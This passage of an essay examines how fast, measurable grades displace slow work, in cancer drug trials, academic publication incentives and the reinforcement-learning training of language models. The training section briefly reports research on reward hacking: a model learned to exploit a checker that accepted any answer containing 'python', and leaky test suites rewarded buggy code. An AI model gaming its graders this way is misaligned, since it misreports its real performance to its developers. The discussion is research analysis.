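Public funders' choices are an imperfect guide to what society should want. These funders may fill gaps that companies leave, in which case their choices would understate society's preference for speed. They may also study surgery and other treatments that no company can patent. But these possibilities don't easily explain the history of cancer prevention, where trials are especially long. By the time of the study, the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Each had either public funding for its main trials or a surrogate endpoint, such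 as human papillomavirus infection for cervical cancer vaccines.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of trials in the world's least developed countries, disputes the pattern of less research where results take longer. It found that companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and noted that survival is high for three of these. But these cancers are also very common, and a large market can attract research even if long trials discourage it. Budish and colleagues found their effect after adjusting for market size.

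The evidence that delay displaces work is strong. Survival is an accurate grade, so gaming can't explain the neglect of slow trials, and the neglect disappears where an earlier grade is available. However, the companies are avoiding late profits, and they may know that a slow project is promising. The earlier calculation about delay was for a system that can't learn which slow work is good until the scores arrive, and cancer trials are less direct evidence about such a system.

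### How many years of life were lost

Budish and colleagues also used blood cancers to estimate how much the long waits reduced survival. They drew a line relating each blood cancer's five-year survival in 1973 to its five-year survival in 2003, then assumed that other cancers would have followed the same line if their trials had been equally short. Under that assumption, five-year survival for the other cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, going from no patients surviving five years to all patients doing so corresponded to 8.1 more years of life per patient, so an increase of 13.2 points corresponded to about 1.07 more years.

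For everyone in the United States diagnosed in 2003 with one of these other cancers, the total came to about 890,000 years of life, or $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life.

Five-year survival can rise because doctors find cancers earlier, even if nobody lives longer. Budish and colleagues reply that screening expanded mostly for cancers such as breast and prostate, which would make the advantage of blood cancers look smaller than it was. The assumption that other cancers could have followed the same pattern as blood cancers is harder to defend, because they would have needed surrogates as good as blood counts and equally good scientific opportunities. The estimate also includes the benefit of getting any answer sooner, so it doesn't measure how much companies' choices differ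 from society's.

### When the early measurement is wrong

The obvious remedy is to find more surrogates, which has worked very well for heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Later trials helped confirm that lowering them protects patients, so companies could test heart drugs without waiting for heart attacks. Few companies would have paid for this research, because their competitors could have used the results too.

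A bad surrogate, on the other hand, gives quick results that don't show whether a drug helps patients. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, but the protein doesn't drive the cancer. A drug could therefore lower it without helping anyone live longer. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that a surrogate must predict how the outcome changes after treatment, not just correlate with the outcome.

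A surrogate can also miss harm. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for metastatic breast cancer because it appeared to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues say patients did not live longer because the treatment itself killed some of them. The FDA withdrew this approval in 2011.

Avastin's approval was an **accelerated approval**, a route the FDA created in 1992 for serious diseases. A drug can qualify if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the drug can receive full approval, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

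Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each to see how often later trials confirmed the drugs' early promise. Only 43 per cent had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, although 63 per cent had received full approval. At least nine drugs therefore received full approval without showing either benefit.

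The other 57 per cent were not all failures. OncLive's *In 5 year span of FDA accelerated approvals in cancer* reports that seven of the 46 were still waiting for results, so about half of those with results had shown a benefit. Some trials also let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer got worse, which can hide a real improvement in survival. But in a larger count, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival.

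Early access has still helped many people. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, who received drugs through accelerated approval. About 45 per cent received a drug that extends survival, and 17 per cent received one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for more than two thirds of those years.

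These gains can't be directly compared with Budish and colleagues' 890,000 lost years. Naci and colleagues counted the benefit of getting drugs earlier than under the normal rules. They did not count drugs that companies would never have developed if they had to wait for survival results, the loss that most concerned Budish and colleagues. A full account of surrogates would include both effects, as well as the harm from drugs that don't work.

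### Making companies finish the slow trial

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a drug go on sale based on results that can be measured quickly, then uses a longer confirmatory trial to decide whether it stays on sale. But once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get the drug. By 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out that the FDA could already withdraw a drug if its maker did not pursue the trial with "due diligence". However, the agency had seldom withdrawn cancer approvals.

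In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The same law created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and required companies to report on their trials every 180 days. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA will generally regard a trial as under way if it has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. These criteria come from the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which was still a non-binding draft in May 2026.

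The FDA had become stricter even before the law changed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when the drugs were approved, some of the fall is automatic, because an approval granted in 2020 could not yet have lasted nine years.

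The evidence on full approvals is less clear. The same analysis found that the average wait for full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years. But *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), the American Association for Cancer Research's summary of the study by Liu and colleagues, reports that the wait rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among the drugs they followed.

Regulators can approve a drug on an early measure, such as tumour response, while a larger trial tests it further. In November 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to an injectable form of amivantamab for advanced head and neck cancer, after tumours responded in 42 per cent of patients. OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026) notes that the larger confirmatory trial was already under way.

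Even a finished confirmatory trial may not measure survival. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogates again at the confirmatory stage. Many drugs never reach that stage, because the requirement to run a confirmatory trial comes with accelerated approval. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates. The 2022 reforms therefore do little to ensure that anyone finds out whether those drugs help patients live longer.

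## Scientists evaluated by papers, citations and short grants

A cancer trial eventually gives a result that nearly everyone accepts, but most scientific work never gets such a clear grade. Decades may pass before anyone knows how much a finding mattered. Universities and funders can't wait that long to decide whom to hire and support, so they rely on what they can count within a few years, mainly papers, citations and grants.

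These counts could lead scientists to game them by getting more papers out of the same research, for example by splitting one study into three. They could also displace work on questions that are slow to produce papers. There is much more evidence of gaming than of displacement.

### Australia pays universities by the paper

In 1995 the Australian government added publications to the formula it used to divide part of its research money among universities. In 1996 publications had a weight of 12.5 per cent in the main fund, compared with 82.5 per cent for outside research income. A book counted as five articles. Butler (2004) calculated in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* that this made a journal article worth A$761. By 2002 the government was distributing far more money by formula, and an article was worth A$3,307.

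The formula ignored quality beyond peer review, so a university earned the same for a paper in *Nature* as for one in an obscure journal. Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to departments or even individuals.

To see how academics responded, Butler used the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific journals. She sorted the journals into four groups by their average citations per paper, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group:

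| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2 per cent | +28 per cent |
| Second quarter | −8 per cent | +15 per cent |
| Third quarter | +22 per cent | +55 per cent |
| Least cited quarter | −4 per cent | +100 per cent |

Suppose a university had 100 papers in each of the four groups and its output grew at the later rates. Its total would rise from 400 papers to 598, and the share in the two better groups would fall from 50 to 41 per cent. The typical paper would appear in a less cited journal, even though the university would have 43 more papers in the better groups than before.

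Butler makes a good case that the funding rules contributed to this increase. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers were growing no faster than before. The growth appeared in every broad field of science. There was no similar turning point in output from hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, none of which the formula covered. In Spain, which paid researchers bonuses for publishing in prestigious journals, output also rose above the earlier trend.

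Part of the increase in Butler's figures may have come from academics sending indexed journals papers that they would once have published elsewhere, rather than from extra research. They had a reason to do so, because auditors automatically accepted any indexed journal as peer reviewed, while universities had to prove that other journals qualified.

In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the formula, because counting them seemed to have encouraged volume at the expense of quality. It kept the count after the universities' association objected that no other quality measure met all the requirements for distributing money across the sector. At the time, more than half of the universities, especially smaller ones, were getting more than the standard 10 per cent of their main formula funding from publications.

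### Did the quality of Australian research fall?

Butler's better-known claim is that the impact of Australian research declined. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, she reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 OECD countries ranked by citation impact. She blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which money followed publication counts and few people paid attention to quality.

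Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of research output and the quality of its research both rose after the new funding began. They also had difficulty finding a decline in a reconstruction of Butler's data. They concluded that if this kind of funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

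The dates are also a problem for Butler's claim. Australia fell in the ranking between 1988 and 1993, but universities only began reporting their publications in 1993, and the count didn't affect funding until 1995. The formula therefore can't have caused the fall, though other kinds of evaluation may have contributed to it.

But this doesn't establish that the formula improved research. Much else changed in Australian science over the same years, so a rise after the policy began is weak evidence that the policy caused it. Van den Besselaar and colleagues agree with Butler that Australia's share of publications rose. Butler found that the biggest increase was in less cited journals, but output rose in the most cited journals too, so research overall may still have improved. Paying by the paper probably produced more papers, particularly in less cited journals, but there is no good evidence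 that it made Australian research worse.

An obvious fix is to give more credit for better publications, as Norway did when it based some university funding on publication counts. Researchers also dispute whether this worked better than the Australian formula. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argue that a paper favouring the Norwegian version drew a conclusion its own evidence contradicted.

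Neither side of the Australian dispute measured whether academics changed the questions they studied. An extra paper in a little-cited journal reflects displacement only if it came from a switch to easier research. It might instead be one part of a larger study, or a minor result that would once have gone unpublished.

### How weak methods can spread without cheating

Counting papers can also make research less reliable, even if every scientist is honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, demonstrate this with a computer model of 100 competing labs. Each round works as follows:

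1. Each lab may start a study. Labs that put more effort into each study start fewer of them.
2. The lab tests a hypothesis. Only one in ten new hypotheses is true.
3. If the result is positive, the lab publishes it and earns one point. A negative result on a new hypothesis earns nothing.
4. The model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most points founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

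In the model, poor methods spread only because labs that publish more have more descendants. No lab plans anything or knows that its methods are poor.

Effort, *e*, runs from 1 to 100. A lab starts a study in a given round with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*). A lab's statistical power, *W*, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is false, the chance of a positive result is

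α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes α 5 per cent, the usual standard in many sciences. If power stays at 0.8, the formulas give these averages for one lab over 100 rounds:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36 per cent |
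| 15 | 76 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69 per cent |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88 per cent |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one, so its methods spread. When effort could change from one generation of labs to the next, it fell towards the minimum and false findings came to dominate the literature. The careless lab also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies with the same statistical power, but readers can't tell its eight true findings from its 60 false ones.

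Most of the careless lab's advantage comes from false positives. It starts only 60 per cent more studies than the careful lab, but each study is more than five times as likely to produce a paper. The advantage shrinks when true hypotheses are more common. If half of new hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, the careless lab would publish about 2.8 times as many papers as the careful one. Its methods would still spread, but careful work would be much more competitive.

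Smaldino and McElreath then let the labs in their model repeat published studies. A replication earned half a point whatever its result, and a lab whose original finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still declined, though more slowly.

Even such a large penalty doesn't work, because new labs in the model copy only the highest scorer in each sample. Once replication is common, careless labs do badly on average, but a few are lucky and nobody checks their false findings. These labs have many papers and no penalties, so they tend to have the highest scores. The result might be different in a field where new labs learned from typical labs instead of the most successful ones.

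*The natural selection of good science* (2020) reports a more hopeful result from a later model, in which labs can spend effort on theory to help them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. High effort then returns and false positives become much rarer, even without replication. This suggests that the decline in the earlier model happens partly because labs cannot choose their hypotheses well.

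Smaldino and McElreath also looked for evidence in 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved over five decades despite repeated warnings. We would expect this if careers did not reward better methods, but habit or a lack of money for larger samples could also explain it. The reviews also show methods staying poor, whereas the model predicts that they get worse.

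The labs in the model differ in their methods but not their subjects, so an unintended form of gaming spreads rather than a preference for quick subjects.

### A limit of two papers a month

AI tools have since made papers much easier to write. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, after a brief check by volunteer moderators. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from October 1 arXiv would limit each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improved its moderation. The September submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

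Gault (2026) reports that arXiv was receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time.

The salami papers are clear evidence that researchers split projects into several papers. A thin paper on its own is harder to interpret, because it could be a slice of a bigger project or a small project chosen because it was quick. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026). They may have grown because many researchers switched to the subject. But AI was also attracting money and attention for other reasons, and people already working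 on it could use AI to produce more papers.

The limit of two submissions a month restricts how much of the moderators' time each researcher can use, without requiring anyone to decide which papers are good. It also makes splitting a study into several papers less rewarding. A researcher who has used both submissions this month gains nothing from cutting the next study in two, and may do better to put everything in one paper. The limit doesn't affect most researchers, who write far fewer than 24 papers a year.

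The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi objects that the limit could hold back good research, since a scientist using AI tools and automated equipment may now get real results in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of a researcher's monthly allowance.

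Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit. Submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent from September, which is a day shorter. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell.

### Scientists with more time

If short deadlines keep scientists away from slow questions, giving them more time should change what they study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this by comparing two ways of funding US biomedical research.

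The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction freely and is lenient about early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, gives grants for particular projects. These grants typically last three to five years, and a scientist who has little to show by the end may not get another. The HHMI appointment is closer to a low-powered incentive, because its renewal depends less on early results.

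HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with everyone else would not show the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their chance of an HHMI appointment, then gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the appointees (propensity-score weighting). Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments (difference-in-differences), which removes any fixed difference in ability between the groups.

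The HHMI appointments increased the scientists' total number of papers by an estimated 39 per cent and their number of papers in the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

The HHMI scientists' failures rose roughly in line with their total output, so the proportion of their papers that failed hardly changed, while the proportion that became major successes rose by about 40 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues see the extra failures as a sign of greater risk-taking, but that would normally raise both proportions. Citations may also miss the most relevant failures, because an experiment that comes to nothing often produces no paper.

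There is better evidence that the scientists changed what they worked on. Azoulay and colleagues followed each scientist's topics using the standard subject keywords that indexers assign to biomedical papers. After their appointments, HHMI scientists moved further from their own earlier keywords than the comparison group did, and used keywords that were newer to science. Splitting one study into several papers would not produce this pattern, because those papers tend to have much the same keywords.

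The main weakness is selection. Weighting can only balance what is in the data, and HHMI's reviewers knew things that a publication record doesn't show. They may have favoured people who were already about to start something new, in which case some of the change would have happened anyway. The rise in failures is some evidence that HHMI didn't simply pick future stars, who might be expected to have fewer failures, but it isn't strong evidence because people who write more papers usually have more failures too.

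Even if the appointments caused the whole change, longer deadlines may not have been the reason. HHMI scientists also received generous funding, freedom from project plans, and prestige. Prestige alone can attract citations, although it doesn't explain a change of subject as easily. To isolate the effect of time, a funder could randomly give equally promising scientists either three years or seven, with the same money per year and the same freedom.

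### AI tools and the range of topics

A larger study suggests that AI tools may help individual scientists while narrowing what science as a whole investigates. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers whose research relied on AI methods, from older machine learning to recent generative models.

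Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became research project leaders more than a year earlier. These are comparisons between different people, and ambitious scientists with large labs may have adopted AI first, so the tools probably account for only part of the gap.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to represent each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. The AI papers covered a range about 4.6 per cent smaller than other papers in the same field. Papers that cited the same AI study were also less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI work leads to many separate follow-ups and less shared discussion.

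This is evidence about what scientists study, and splitting alone can't explain it. Splitting adds points close to existing ones, but the samples were the same size, and the AI papers had moved towards the areas with the most data. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

A 4.6 per cent contraction is small next to a threefold difference in output. The contraction was also measured in samples of equal size, so a field that produces many more papers could still cover more topics in total than before, even if each hundred papers cover a slightly narrower range.

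It is also unclear how much evaluation contributes to the narrowing. AI tools work best on problems like those in AI benchmarks, with plenty of data and a known answer to predict. Scientists might therefore move towards such problems even if nobody counted their papers. But a university that rewards papers and citations gives them another reason to move, and gives those who stay with data-poor questions less chance of promotion. Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these two causes. Researchers could try to separate them by testing whether the narrowing is weaker among scientists with secure long-term funding, who have the same tools but less need to publish quickly.

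## Training language models on answers a program can check

Grades shape a language model much more directly than they shape a scientist's career. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The program might compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against a test suite or check a formal proof. Developers use RLVR after a model has learned to predict text, and it accounts for much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and coding.

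### One round of training

The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's **advantage**.
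4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, because GRPO reinforces rarer successes more strongly. It reinforces a lucky guess after bad reasoning as strongly as a sound solution.

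If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At a 2 per cent success rate, eight attempts have a 15 per cent chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance.

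A task with no grader can't update the model at this stage, and people can't easily do the grading instead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small experiment that trained a model for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem, or about 1.6 million answers in total. Grading them at one minute each would take a person more than 13 years of full-time work.

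### When the program makes mistakes

Suppose a program wrongly rejects 30 per cent of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30 per cent of incorrect ones. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and incorrect ones earn 0.3. The difference, which is the training signal, is 0.4, compared with 1 for a program that makes no errors. In general, the signal is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

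The random variation in the rewards doesn't shrink with the signal, so reaching the same precision takes more attempts. If half of the model's answers are correct, it takes about 1/0.4², or roughly six, times as many. If a quarter are correct, it takes eight times as many.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning down. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, so the formula is only a rough guide. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) adds that more computing can't make training succeed once the two error rates sum to 1 or more, and that accepting wrong answers tends to do more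 damage than rejecting right ones.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, only 0.6 per cent of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6 per cent when it was trained with an accurate checker. Such gaming could happen even with a checker that makes few mistakes on the answers the model gives before training.

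### Which tasks get a grader

Developers call a training task and its surroundings an environment. It might be a code repository with a bug to fix, or a copy of a website where the system has to find a flat. A developer can run an AI system in a piece of software without deciding what counts as success, but an environment also needs a way to assess the attempts, as a talk published by AI Engineer (2025) points out.

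The need for answers that a program can check influences what people build. Mathematics and coding came first. One founder told Barber and Denain that demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports, was about to explode because laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Valuable work that is hard to quantify doesn't meet the second criterion. Even within coding, a researcher complained that many solutions pass the same tests although some are better designed.

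The costs help explain this. Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, with complex software tasks occasionally reaching $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task.

By that estimate, a grader that is wrong 30 per cent of the time in both directions would raise the cost in the earlier example to about $15,000, because it would require six times as many attempts. A developer could therefore pay up to $12,600 extra for a perfect grader and still break even. If nobody knew how to grade a task better, the developer would have to pay the full $15,000 or choose another task, even if the first were just as valuable as one with an answer key.

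Companies can also pay experts to make new kinds of work gradable. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data company Mercor describes recruiting lawyers, doctors and bankers to build environments and tests. *Veritas* (2026) tries to automate the writing of checkers, since most tasks collected from real use come without one. Its checkers agree with official ones better than checkers from seven simpler systems do. On one set of tasks, its checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often accepted wrong work.

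Buyers care about more than ease of grading. Mathematics problems are among the easiest to grade, yet one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for them might be shrinking, and a founder said training on them transfers less well to other abilities. The interviews are good evidence that graders affect what gets built, although many interviewees sell environments and have a reason to expect growth.

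### How developers divide computing power

Some of the displacement happens inside the training algorithm. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups of answers that all received the same reward. Developers also discard tasks that have become too easy, which one interviewee said happens at a pass rate of about 70 per cent. Both practices sensibly avoid waste, and they direct computing power to tasks that have a grader and that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

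Tasks without a reliable grader can still be used in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good examples. The developer needs only one good answer and no way to score bad ones. One interviewee described this as more practical when good examples are easy to produce but reliable graders are not. Models may therefore learn hard-to-grade work by imitation rather than by the trial and error used for mathematics.

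It is harder to say how much computing power each kind of work receives. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Neither figure separates spending on easily graded tasks from other spending.

Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare it with letting a finished model reason for longer. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much computing in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much when answering. If a laboratory with a fixed budget keeps pursuing those gains, it has to cut other training.

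### Scores at release

Easily graded tasks also have an advantage when a company decides whether a new model is better than the last one. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test that the company repeats at every release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

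The essay gives no comparably precise measure of whether other engineers can understand and build on Claude's code. It reports that many staff thought the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the time of writing, though they didn't fully agree. A manager comparing two models can chart the speed-up but has to discuss how easy the code is to understand and build on. Anthropic doesn't say that the speed test decides whether it releases a model, so this is evidence of which scores are available at a release, but only weak evidence of which ones determine the decision.

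### Testing verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has the five properties he lists. He also predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it will be to train AI to do it. This should give AI a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks than on others.

The word "solvable" makes part of this prediction hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem isn't solvable. Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly guesses and checks solutions. It has produced several innovations in mathematics and practical operations, and the hexagon puzzle is typical of the problems it suits. But Wei already knew of these results when he made the prediction, so they illustrate verifier's law better than they test it.

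Formal proofs should also suit AI, because checking a proof in Lean is far easier than finding one. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may not match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that found thousands of faults, including statements that a bad translation had made trivially true. Translation errors matter less for a short and famous conjecture, because many experts can compare the formal version with the original.

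Showing that AI improves faster on checkable tasks requires comparing them with tasks that are harder to check. Mathematics and coding allow such a comparison, because test suites are usually less reliable than mathematical answer keys. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several solutions and found consistently larger gains in mathematics than in coding. It attributes the difference partly to noisy tests and partly to the wider variety of ways a program can fail. *GlyphBench* (2026), which trained models on 100 problems of each kind, also found that learning was slower and noisier in coding.

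These results fit verifier's law, but coding may be harder to learn. A cleaner experiment would train identical models on the same coding problems, one with thorough tests and the other with patchy ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) ran a similar experiment. The patchy tests raised the training score by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to code with real bugs, but the models did about equally well on new problems. Moderately bad tests therefore overstated progress without doing much harm to learning.

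### Do gains spread to fuzzy tasks?

If practice on checkable problems improves everything else, it matters much less that tasks that are hard to grade get little direct training. As in the earlier example of a coding system, even modest transfer can make an uneven division of training effort almost harmless.

Anthropic argues in its essay that every capability it can measure, including ones that feel "squishier", has so far followed the same upward curve. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026.

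The rival view is that skills that are harder to grade gain less from this training and may stop improving at a lower level. Anthropic's figures don't rule that out. A Claude model judged both results, and Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the human's decision had room for improvement. Anthropic's example of an open-ended task was finding out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. An engineer would struggle to specify that work in advance, but anyone can see whether the crashes stop. Writing and advice often lack such a clear sign of success.

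The shared curve also can't show whether skills transfer, because companies train their models on many things at once. A skill may have improved because the model practiced mathematics or because the company trained that skill directly. "Every capability we can measure" also leaves out the capabilities that are hardest to grade.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran an experiment that separates these possibilities. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, graded by a program, and another on ordinary chat requests, graded by a **reward model**, which is a model trained on people's preferences to score whole responses.

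| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics practice raised scores on one conversation test by 45 per cent as much as direct practice did, and on the other by 71 per cent as much. More of the same kind of training didn't seem to close the gap. An existing model that had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two tests. This is the best evidence here that skills that are hard to grade can level off at a lower level when they depend on transfer from other training.

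The chat copy almost matched the mathematics copy at mathematics, but did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems. A developer at this scale could therefore move much of its training to conversation and lose little mathematical ability. The result also counts against a strict reading of verifier's law, since a fast grader with no answer key was enough to raise scores on an open-ended task.

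The conversation may not have improved as much as those scores suggest. Model judges scored both conversation tests, and they may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, the chat copy still won, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31 points to 13. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable checker tend to produce fluent but poor text, which a judge might rate highly. Yin and colleagues also tested only single responses, so their results don't show whether following the model's advice would leave anyone better off.

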